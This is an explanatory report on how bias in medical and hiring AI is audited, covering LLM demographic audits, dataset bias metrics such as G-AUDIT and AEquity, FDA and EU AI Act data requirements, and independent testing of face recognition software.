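*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) audited nine LLMs using 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each model saw every case in 32 versions, one with no stated identity and 31 with different social or demographic labels, which produced more than 1.7 million answers in total. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as doctors judged necessary. They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income.

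It's hard to think of a medical reason why income should decide who needs a scan. Differences for other labels may be partly justified, because homelessness affects which treatments are practical and sex changes the likely causes of abdominal pain. Swapping the label shows whether the answer changes, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which answer is right.

The method also detects only one source of bias. Real patients differ in how they describe pain, what earlier doctors wrote about them and which tests they have already had. A tool could ignore the word "Black" and still do worse for Black patients because their records contain less information.

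### Why realistic prompts give different results

Hiring audits usually test for bias by changing the name on a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked well in the plain prompts used in earlier studies. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, and the same instructions no longer prevented these differences.

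Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve and it rates one group a fifth of a standard deviation higher than another.

| Instruction | Interviewed, lower-rated group | Interviewed, higher-rated group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject only the clearly unqualified | 99% | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| Accept only the top candidates | 10% | 14% | 0.72 |

The bias is the same in both rows, but almost everyone passes under a lenient prompt, so an auditor who used that prompt would report a nearly perfect ratio.

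Training may also matter. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and a short prompt containing little more than a name and a job looks like the examples used in that training. The model may not apply what it learned to a long prompt about company culture. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without access to the training data.

The direction of the bias also depends on the system. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%. An auditor therefore can't apply one product's result to another, or a bare model's result to the product built on it. The test must use the vendor's actual instructions, cut-off and documents.

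Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that worked consistently. They identified the parts of the model's internal representation that encode race and sex and neutralised them while the model ran, which cut the gap to below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a vendor that rents access to a model over the internet can't use it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

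In September 2026 the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device using generative AI, which produces text, images or other open-ended content. Innolitics, however, points to a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, that includes a narrow LLM function supervised by clinicians. The FDA had set out its thinking and asked for comments on August 18 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy.

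The paper starts with the problem of open-ended outputs. Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs, but for these devices the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo a set of benchmark tests, then a demonstration that it works in more realistic conditions. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it. This requirement fits the evidence from hiring, where a few lines of instructions changed the result.

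Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, including performance across subgroups, such as people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy, and whether answers stay the same when a tester repeats or rephrases a question. The paper warns that public benchmarks may be contaminated, too easy for current models or unrepresentative of patients. It would allow an LLM as grader if the LLM met the same standard as human experts, who should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. That standard excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the grader could still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Comparing the grader's judgments with clinicians' judgments for each subgroup would address this more directly.

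The options for the second stage range from running the device on past patients' data to a prospective trial. Intermediate options are "shadow" use, where the device runs but nobody treating the patient sees its output, and consultations with actors playing patients. Makers could add synthetic cases where real data are scarce. Data are usually scarcest for small groups, so results for these patients would depend most on the assumptions used to generate the cases.

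To deal with undisclosed training data, the FDA suggests voluntary "master files". A foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information about where the training data came from and how the model performs for different subgroups, and device makers could cite the file without seeing its contents. The FDA recognises that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Even a complete file might help less than it appears to, because a developer can describe its sources without knowing which of them caused a particular bias.

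### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over what to test. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to measuring "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, and standards that industry helps to write. Testing specific tasks does make bias easier to measure, because a device's sensitivity for a group can't be measured until somebody defines the cases it should catch. But the FDA would already choose benchmarks according to each device's intended use, so the two positions are closer than their wording suggests. Deciding who writes the tests is harder, because the companies that know best how their products fail also gain most from tests that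 avoid those failures.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a law firm's commentary, raises the more basic objection that the paper discusses how to measure performance but not how makers should set the requirements that would determine pass marks. Without those requirements, a maker could report a performance gap between dialects and nobody could tell whether the device had failed. Lenz also describes the benchmarks as reusable. Reuse lets the FDA compare devices, but each use risks leaking the questions into training data, so a shared benchmark would need secret questions and a steady supply of new ones.

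Commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for the results. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools and should be responsible for their safety and performance. A hospital certainly can't inspect a model's training data. Often the device maker can't either, and the company that can isn't the one applying to the FDA.

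The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. The change would also save the firm's clients money. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring, but said vendors do not always keep their products working well. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

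Monitoring would reveal a sudden change after a model update. But it is a weaker substitute for testing performance for each group before launch, because some people who are wrongly reassured by a device will go home without any record of the mistake.

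## How much bias can be detected from the dataset alone?

Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and show a lung disease in 10% of A and 7% of B. The disease may really be rarer in B, or doctors may have missed 30 of B's 100 cases. An auditor often has only the file to go on, with no corrected labels and no data from elsewhere. In this invented file, each X-ray looks either abnormal or normal:

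| | Abnormal X-ray, recorded as ill | Normal X-ray, recorded as ill | All recorded as ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 170 | 20 of 830 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Group B | 56 of 170 | 14 of 830 | 70 of 1,000 |

Several research teams have developed methods to search a dataset for bias. These methods are good at finding some faults, such as clues left by a scanner, but much worse at finding missed diagnoses.

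### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues found that faulty labels usually do more damage than people missing from the data. They also proposed a "Data Bias Profile" of three measures. In the formulas below, *a* is the historically advantaged group and *d* is the disadvantaged one.

The representation difference compares the groups' shares of the data:

RD = P(group *a*) − P(group *d*).

RD is zero for the hospital file. An auditor can't identify underrepresentation from RD alone, because that also requires knowing each group's share of the people the tool will serve. RD is also a poor guide to harm. It is 0.78 for Folktables, where leaving out everyone who was not white did not change the sensitivity gap, but only 0.08 for the NIH X-rays, where leaving out women widened the gap.

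sAUC, the measure of proxies, is the AUC for predicting a person's group from the other inputs. In the hospital file, equal numbers of X-rays look abnormal in A and B, so the X-rays don't help predict the group and sAUC is 0.5. If the file also contained postcodes and the groups lived in separate areas, sAUC would be 1.

The separation difference (SD) is meant to detect label bias. The auditor trains a model on the recorded labels and tests it on held-out records from the same file. Let AUC(*i*, *j*) be the probability that a recorded case from group *i* scores higher than a recorded non-case from group *j*. Then

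within-group difference = AUC(*a*, *a*) − AUC(*d*, *d*)

cross-group difference = AUC(*a*, *d*) − AUC(*d*, *a*)

and SD is the average of the two. Rearranging the terms makes it easier to interpret:

SD = ½[AUC(*a*, *a*) + AUC(*a*, *d*)] − ½[AUC(*d*, *a*) + AUC(*d*, *d*)].

Each half is the chance that a group's recorded case outranks a non-case, where the non-case is equally likely to come from either group. A positive SD therefore means the model ranks the disadvantaged group's recorded cases lower than the other group's. A model will do this whether it has learned from faulty labels to predict less disease in the disadvantaged group or has correctly learned that the group has less disease.

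In the hospital file with postcodes, a recorded case from A outranks a non-case 91% of the time and a recorded case from B does so 78% of the time, so SD is 0.13. Without postcodes, the model can't distinguish the groups, so both figures are 84% and SD is zero. These values are the same whether doctors missed 30 cases or none.

### How the measures responded to added bias

Ceccon and colleagues tested the measures by damaging datasets in known ways. This time they damaged the training and test data in the same way, since a real auditor would have no clean test set. They removed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group, or flipped up to 95% of its positive labels. To strengthen the proxies, they added an input that combined the person's group with random noise, then reduced the noise in steps until the input matched the group exactly.

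Each measure mostly responded to the fault it was designed to detect. RD rose linearly as people were removed from the dataset, SD rose as more labels were flipped, and sAUC rose as the added proxy grew stronger. In each case the other measures stayed fairly flat, although SD and sAUC varied widely when very few people from the disadvantaged group remained.

The exception was Compas, where SD barely rose however many labels Ceccon and colleagues flipped. The weak proxies for race in that dataset may explain this, because a model that can't identify the group can't rank its cases lower. But SD did rise in Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak, so weak proxies can't be the whole explanation. A low SD is therefore poor evidence that the labels are sound.

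The experiment also doesn't show that SD can distinguish label bias from a real difference between groups. It compares each dataset with a copy in which only the labels have been corrupted, so the true rates are the same in both. An auditor has only one version of the dataset and doesn't know what SD would have been with correct labels. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using the profile to document datasets and choose remedies for unfairness. But they offer no thresholds for separating mild from excessive bias, so for now they consider the profile useful for comparing datasets.

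### Looking for shortcuts with G-AUDIT

An auditor can also check every recorded attribute, including technical ones such as image size. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called G-AUDIT, from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. G-AUDIT scores each attribute on "utility", which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and "detectability", which is how well a model can recover the attribute from the data. A model is most likely to use an attribute as a shortcut when both scores are high.

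Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*,

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*),

with an adjustment for chance. H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. To measure detectability, the auditor divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one to predict the attribute, and tests it on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the auditor calculates the mutual information between the true and predicted attributes.

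If most of the cancers in a collection came from one clinic, a model could guess the clinic just by recognising cancer. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models on the sick and the healthy when the disease affects the image. It doesn't do this when the inputs affect the outcome, as when a patient's condition on admission affects survival, because separating patients by outcome can create misleading links. Suppose that wounds and infections both kill patients but are unrelated among patients in general. Among patients who died, those without wounds would be more likely to have had an infection.

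Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three technical attributes scored highest on both measures. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, yet a model could still recover the original height and width. An auditor who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the most likely shortcuts.

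The scores don't show how much harm a shortcut could do, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated a worst case. They added an artificial marker to the images, varied how closely it matched the label in training, and tested the models on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong answer. When the marker's utility was similar to that of the technical attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. A real shortcut would probably do less harm, because it would be harder to detect than the marker and its link with the disease would rarely reverse completely.

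The method also works on text and tables. In doctors' notes from Johns Hopkins, labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. This doesn't rule out unequal results by race or sex, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing test result can indicate that a doctor saw no need for the test.

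*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, checked it against results from hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified almost invisible artefacts. However, the method can examine only recorded attributes. It also assumes that any real link between an attribute and the label will show up as positive mutual information. This assumption can fail if, for example, one scanner is associated with more disease in men and less in women, and the two effects cancel out. Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a fault or a legitimate clue, as age often is.

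G-AUDIT would probably not detect the problem in the hospital file. Knowing a person's group removes only about 0.5% of the uncertainty about whether they have a recorded diagnosis, so the group's utility would be no more than about 0.005. That would put it near sex on the list for the skin images, even if doctors had missed 30% of B's cases.

### How much data each group needs

AEquity computes the AEq statistic, which differed between high-risk Black and white patients when the label was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. The auditor takes a small sample with equal numbers from each group, such as 1,024 patients, and trains a network to compress each patient's data, then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error falls as the number of training examples grows. The method uses the curvature of that decline to estimate how many examples the group needs, and AEq is the base-2 logarithm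 of that number. The difference of 0.47 for the cost label means one racial group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other.

The method can also guide data collection. The auditor calculates AEq for each group and for the groups combined. The recommendation is to collect balanced data if combining the groups doesn't raise the value, and to concentrate on one group if it does. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested this on nine findings in chest X-rays and reported that it cut the difference in AUC between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%.

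Those percentages make the benefit look more consistent than it was. For a partly collapsed lung, AUC improved for both groups, from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. The 96.5% reduction was for an enlarged heart, where the original gap was only about one percentage point. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the gap narrowed by 29%, but AUC fell by about four points for both groups.

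The rule for choosing a group is also unclear. The researchers say that a higher AEq suggests a need for more or better data. In a national health survey, AEq for predicting death within five years was 7.0 for white participants and 6.6 for Black participants, yet the researchers prioritised data from Black participants. This reduced the racial gap in AUC, but it is hard to see how another auditor would have made the same choice from the AEq values.

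AEquity can detect label bias when the label picks out different kinds of patients in each group, as cost did, but not when doctors miss cases at random. In the hospital file, 80% of recorded cases in each group have an abnormal X-ray, so they would look equally easy to learn even if 30% of group B's cases were missing. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't confirm what caused a bias, and that fixing distorted labels requires new ones. They did not test for label bias in the chest X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison.

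### Testing a model on blended images

An FDA laboratory has developed a way to predict what kind of mistake a tool might make on people from a group missing from the test set. The method requires the finished model but no new patients or retraining, so a regulator could use it on a manufacturer's product.

*Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) starts with three test images of patients from the same subgroup, such as Black women in their forties with COVID-19. It blends the three in many proportions and runs the model on every blend. The blends don't look like real patients and have no true label, but if all three originals show COVID-19, the model would ideally classify most of the blends as COVID-19 too. The paper repeats this with 50 sets of three images for each subgroup and calculates how often the model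 keeps the original class.

Researchers tried the method on models that used chest X-rays to predict COVID-19 status, sex, race and age group. The training data included only Black and white patients in their forties or sixties. In ordinary tests, the COVID-19 models were about equally accurate for positive and negative patients (63.8% and 64.1%). With the blended images, however, they predicted "negative" more often than "positive". The models for sex, race and age group also gave one answer more often than the other ("female", "white" and "sixties", respectively).

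The researchers then checked these predictions on patients they had held back because their race or age was missing from the training data. The COVID-19 models correctly classified 75.7% of the negative patients but only 57.2% of the positive ones. The sex models were right for 91.5% of women and 80.4% of men. Overall AUC fell only slightly in either case, so the main change was in the kind of mistake the models made. When given patients who were neither Black nor white, the race models labelled 71.0% of them white.

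The method did less well with Black and white patients from the missing age groups. The race models were right for 78.6% of the Black patients and 76.8% of the white patients, so the predicted preference for "white" did not appear. Burgon and colleagues suggest that the models performed adequately when only one characteristic was new but poorly when both race and age were.

A preferred answer indicates the likely direction of errors but not their size, and an auditor can't use it to rank two models. The method needs at least three patients from each subgroup it starts with and, like any test on existing patients, depends on their group and class being recorded correctly. In an FDA poster, *Predicting AI model behavior on unrepresented subgroups*, Burgon, Petrick and colleagues list the use of a non-clinical task as a limitation and plan to extend the method to clinical ones. They tried only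 one type of network on images from one repository.

### What documentation adds

Some facts about a dataset can't be calculated from it. If a clinic had no X-ray machine for several years, its patients may have no diagnosis in the file. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, which say that the people who assemble datasets should write such facts down. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations. Eighteen of the 29 concern documentation, and the rest concern how developers use the data.

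The documentation should explain which groups are in the data, which are known to be missing, and why. It should state whether patients reported their own race or somebody else recorded it, and how many answers are "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". It should also describe how data went missing, whether this differed between groups, and whether equipment or medical practice changed over time. If the curators are unsure whether a limitation matters, they should disclose it.

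This information helps an auditor choose between explanations. If one ethnic group has fewer scans, for example, its members may have had trouble getting care, lived near hospitals that order fewer scans, or scored lower on a risk calculator that uses ethnicity. An auditor can find the shortage with statistics, but someone who knows the hospitals is much more likely to know the reason for it.

But curators can document only the biases they know about. If doctors failed to recognise a disease in one group and nobody noticed, even an honest and complete document will not mention it. From a warning that a group "may be underdiagnosed", an auditor can't tell whether doctors missed 5% of its cases or 50%. Some details, such as sexual orientation in countries that punish homosexuality, may also be too dangerous to publish for each patient. The recommendations allow curators to give only totals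 in such cases, which protects patients but prevents an auditor from calculating results for that group.

### Two explanations for the same file

Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. The hospital file shows why. Let *m*(*x*) be the share of ill people in B with input *x* whom doctors missed. If doctors never record the disease in a healthy person, then

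P(recorded as ill | *x*, B) = [1 − *m*(*x*)] × P(ill | *x*, B).

The auditor can calculate only the left side. For abnormal X-rays it is 56 out of 170, or 33%. That is equally consistent with a true rate of 33% and no missed cases, a true rate of 47% with 30% missed, and many other combinations.

In group B, 930 people have no diagnosis. The file contains the same X-rays, groups and labels whether 30 of them are ill or none are, so any statistic calculated from it is the same under both explanations. A file with a million patients would give more precise estimates of the 10% and the 7%, but it would not help the auditor choose between the two explanations.

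To treat a result from any of these methods as evidence of bias, an auditor has to assume something the file can't confirm:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Representation difference | The auditor has the right figures for the people the tool will serve. |
| Separation difference | With correct labels, the model would rank both groups' cases equally well. |
| sAUC | A model has some reason to use the group information, such as biased labels. |
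| G-AUDIT | The attribute has no legitimate link to the disease. |
| AEquity | With correct labels, people with the same label would be equally easy to learn in every group. |
| Blended images | The missing patients resemble blends of the patients in the test set. |
| Documentation | The curators know about the errors and disclose them. |

With a strong enough assumption, the auditor can estimate the number of missed cases. For example, if the disease is equally common in A and B, there are 30 missed cases. But the auditor would then be assuming what they wanted to find out.

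A more plausible assumption is that people with the same X-ray result are equally likely to be ill in both groups. In A, 47% of people with abnormal X-rays and 2.4% of people with normal ones are ill. Applying those rates to B gives 80 cases among people with abnormal X-rays and 20 among people with normal ones, so doctors must have missed 30 of the 100. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, harmless scars from old infections were more common in B. If doctors missed nobody, 12% of B's healthy people have abnormal X-rays, compared with 10% of A's, and a difference that small could easily be real.

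The auditor could also look only at X-rays that show the disease unmistakably. If doctors recorded the disease in 70% of B's patients with such images, they must have missed the other 30%. Extending that figure to all of B's cases assumes that doctors miss obvious and subtle cases equally often. They probably miss more of the subtle ones, so 30% would be a minimum for the share of all B's cases that they missed.

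New information could settle the question with a weaker assumption. For example, if experts relabelled a random sample of B's undiagnosed people, we would only have to assume that the experts make few mistakes.

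## What do regulators now ask for, and would it catch these errors?

Besides examining the data file, a regulator can ask a company who wrote the labels and whom the records leave out, and it can withhold approval until the company tests the tool on new data. The FDA and the European Union have set out what they want to know about a tool's data. But the FDA's detailed advice is still a draft, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

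### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes what a maker should put in its application. The FDA uses "should" to mean recommended but not required, so a maker can take another approach that meets the underlying law.

Much of the advice concerns whether the data represent the patients doctors will use the device on. Makers should describe the patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity, how severe their disease was, what other illnesses they had, and what equipment and settings produced the data. They should then break down the results by these characteristics. A maker that lacks some of this information should explain why and justify using the data anyway. If the test includes foreign patients, the maker should compare them and their medical care with patients and care in the United States.

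The FDA also wants makers to sequester the test data (keep it away from the people who develop the model) and to describe in the application the controls that do this. Makers may clean their training data by removing incorrect or incomplete records, but they should process test data only as the finished device would process real data. This advice would help with the problem Chen and colleagues described in skin-disease apps, where a strict filter for blurry photographs made one app look more accurate. A maker could still use such a filter in the test, but only if the product had it too.

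For the reference standard, the FDA asks how many clinicians set it, what their qualifications were, what information they had, and whether they knew each other's answers. It also asks how the maker dealt with unclear or missing results. A reviewer could learn from the maker's replies that the experts had read the same image as the tool, the weakness Alkhattab and Bokhary found in most of the dental studies they examined. However, the draft doesn't rule out a reference standard set this way, and for many imaging devices nothing better is available.

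The FDA had still not published a final version of the guidance by the end of November 2026. Taylor reported that the agency was taking comments until November 30 on the list of priorities that includes it.

A maker must already show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one or provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. A 2022 law requires plans for recruiting diverse participants in studies of certain devices. The FDA can also set "special controls" that every device of a given type must meet. On November 30, 2026, it published orders setting them for two kinds of medical software, including programs that analyse images from swallowed capsule cameras, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). For that software, the controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

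The draft recommends training AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population, but does not require it. Yet Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that all AI algorithms "are required" to be trained on such data. A company that ignores the recommendation breaks no rule, but it may have trouble convincing a reviewer that its device works.

### What the EU AI Act requires

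Article 10 of the AI Act sets legal requirements for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. They must also identify gaps in the data and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

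The Act defines testing data as data used for "an independent evaluation" of the system before it goes on sale, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The definition doesn't mention data from other hospitals or employers, so a provider could argue that a random split of its own records is enough. "Independent" also doesn't mean that an outsider runs the test, since providers usually assess their own systems.

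These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For some of those products, the European Commission can also limit the Act's data requirements if the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

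The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. European privacy law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, so a company may have no lawful way to compare its tool's results by race. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. Companies can use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

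Europe's data protection authorities had worried that companies might use the permission too freely. In January they asked that it be clearly limited in scope, come with strong safeguards, and be used only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Even with the permission, a company can compare groups only if people have told it which group they belong to, and many job applicants in New York declined to.

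### The unfinished standard

Article 10 does not specify how large a gap between groups is acceptable or how many wrong labels are too many. The EU has left such details to CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write technical standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but if a company follows one that the EU has adopted for the Act, regulators presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Davis and Schmidt (2025) conclude in *Standardised bias?* that the Act in effect hands difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

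The standard on bias, EN 18283, is still a draft (prEN 18283). Work began in August 2024, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Germany's standards institute, lists it as a project with no completion date. It will cover bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices. The scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system. If the final text gives companies much freedom to decide which biases they don't want, a provider that specified cost as its target might never examine whether cost was the right one. But the scope also refers to the AI Act, so a provider could not simply declare unlawful discrimination to be wanted.

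Davis and Schmidt doubt that one standard can serve every kind of AI system. A standard general enough to cover both hiring and radiology may be too vague to help with either, and one that prescribes particular tests may suit some systems badly. The Commission has told the standards bodies to bring in experts on fundamental rights. They could explain what discrimination law requires, but they could not tell a hospital how many pneumothoraces its radiologists had missed.

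### Criticism of the UK's approach

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for one. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The report lists regulators' testing of AI systems before they reach the market among the problems with existing protections. The committee wants an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for the rest. It also considers prior approval for high-risk activities.

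The committee objects that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent harm. This matters for errors in training data because an employer or a hospital can rarely inspect the data behind a tool it has bought. Until the law changes, the checks on a tool in the UK will depend on the sector where it is used and which regulator takes an interest.

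### Testing the rules against five errors

The table compares the FDA's draft with Article 10, assuming that companies follow both in good faith.

| Error | FDA draft guidance (recommended) | EU AI Act, Article 10 (binding, not yet applicable) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Likely to be caught if a reviewer asks whether the reference standard reflects the clinical task | Provider must state what the data measure, but usually judges this itself |
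| Faulty labels | Reveals disagreement between experts, but not errors they share | Requires few errors, but sets no method for finding them |
| Missing outcomes | Reveals the gap, but can't fill it | Reveals the gap, but can't fill it |
| Shortcuts | Catches most clues specific to one site | May miss them if the provider tests on its own records |
| Small groups | Asks for results by group, with no fixed minimum size | Requires representative data, with no fixed minimum size |

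Under a rule like Article 10, the developer of the tool that predicted patients' costs would have had to write down the assumption that cost measures the need for care. A doctor who read that might well have objected, but writing it down may change nothing if the only reader is the team that chose the label.

For faulty labels, the FDA's questions about disagreement can even make the worse panel look better. Suppose three radiologists each miss 10% of pneumothoraces, and the majority decides. If they miss cases independently, the panel misses only 2.8% of pneumothoraces, but any two of the radiologists disagree about 18% of them. If instead all three miss the same 10%, because those pneumothoraces are invisible on an X-ray, they never disagree and the panel misses 10%. A reviewer who saw only the rates of disagreement would trust the wrong panel. To find the shared errors, the maker would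 need another kind of evidence, such as CT scans for a sample of patients.

Neither text can supply the outcomes of people whom a bank rejected or a doctor never tested. Article 10 requires a lender to identify this gap and consider how to address it, which is more than many lenders would otherwise publish. But to get "complete" data, the lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default. It could instead report the range of results possible given the missing outcomes, and a standard could usefully require that.

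The FDA's advice is strongest on shortcuts. For example, a test at a new site would have exposed the weakness of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network. It would not expose a sepsis tool's reliance on antibiotic orders, because every hospital has them. To catch that problem, a reviewer has to ask when each input becomes available.

Requiring representative data can leave results for small groups imprecise. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a representative test with 190 sick people will include about four from that group. Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points takes 196 sick people from the group, so a representative test would need 9,800 sick people in all. It is much cheaper to recruit extra patients from the group and then weight the overall result to match the group's actual share of patients.

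### Obermeyer's proposal

The company supplies the evidence under all of these rules. Obermeyer (2025), who led the study of the cost-predicting tool, proposed a different arrangement to a US House committee in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*. Regulators would measure how well an AI tool predicts its outcome in data that represent the whole population and that the tool has never seen. The FDA could run these tests itself or work with professional medical societies.

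The testimony describes the current process as slow and opaque. Approval costs nearly $1 million in consultants and experts, which favours companies that are good at dealing with government over those with the best products. Obermeyer's laboratory has a tool that predicts sudden cardiac death from a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the researchers would have to form a company just to raise the money for approval. Many authorised devices still relied on small datasets from a single site, so the process doesn't reliably produce good evidence.

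Obermeyer discloses in his testimony that he has a financial interest in the proposal. He co-founded Dandelion Health, which holds a large collection of health data and is working with the American Heart Association to evaluate AI tools for heart disease. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but a test body that also sells data to developers would need strict rules to keep testing and sales separate.

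A harder problem is that the question the testimony proposes for regulators, "Does AI predict what it says it does?", would not have caught the care-management tool's bias. The tool predicted the outcome its developer had chosen for both Black and white patients, so it would have passed a test on new, representative data. Its bias showed only in a comparison with patients' illnesses, an outcome the developer had not chosen. An independent tester therefore needs the power to choose the outcome as well as the data. The testimony partly addresses this by suggesting that the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare set the level of performance a tool must reach "against a given outcome".

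Obermeyer also proposes that Congress exempt predictive algorithms from device regulation if they meet standards for performance and safety. This would save money, but regulators might then stop asking makers how they produced their labels. If the test body's labels had the same errors, nobody would be looking for them. It would be safer to add the independent test first and drop parts of the paperwork only after showing that the test can replace them.

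### Face recognition as a working example

Governments already run independent tests of face-recognition software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to submit their programs, then runs them on photographs that the developers don't have. For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people.

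The report compared how often each program wrongly declared photographs of two different people to be a match. For many programs, this rate was 10 to 100 times as high for some groups as for others. It was generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. But several programs from Chinese developers had low rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the training data matter, though the report did not examine those data. Because NIST published the results by developer, buyers could compare programs and avoid the worst ones, which they could not have done from a developer's own test.

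The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search photographs in the Police National Database, and the results became public in December 2025. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the collection returned a false match. At a lower threshold setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so a single figure for Black people would have hidden how much higher the rate was for Black women.

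According to The Guardian, police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, and laboratory testing can't settle how many correct matches are worth one false accusation. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement whose tests showed no statistically significant bias. Whether this is reassuring depends on how many people from each group were in those tests.

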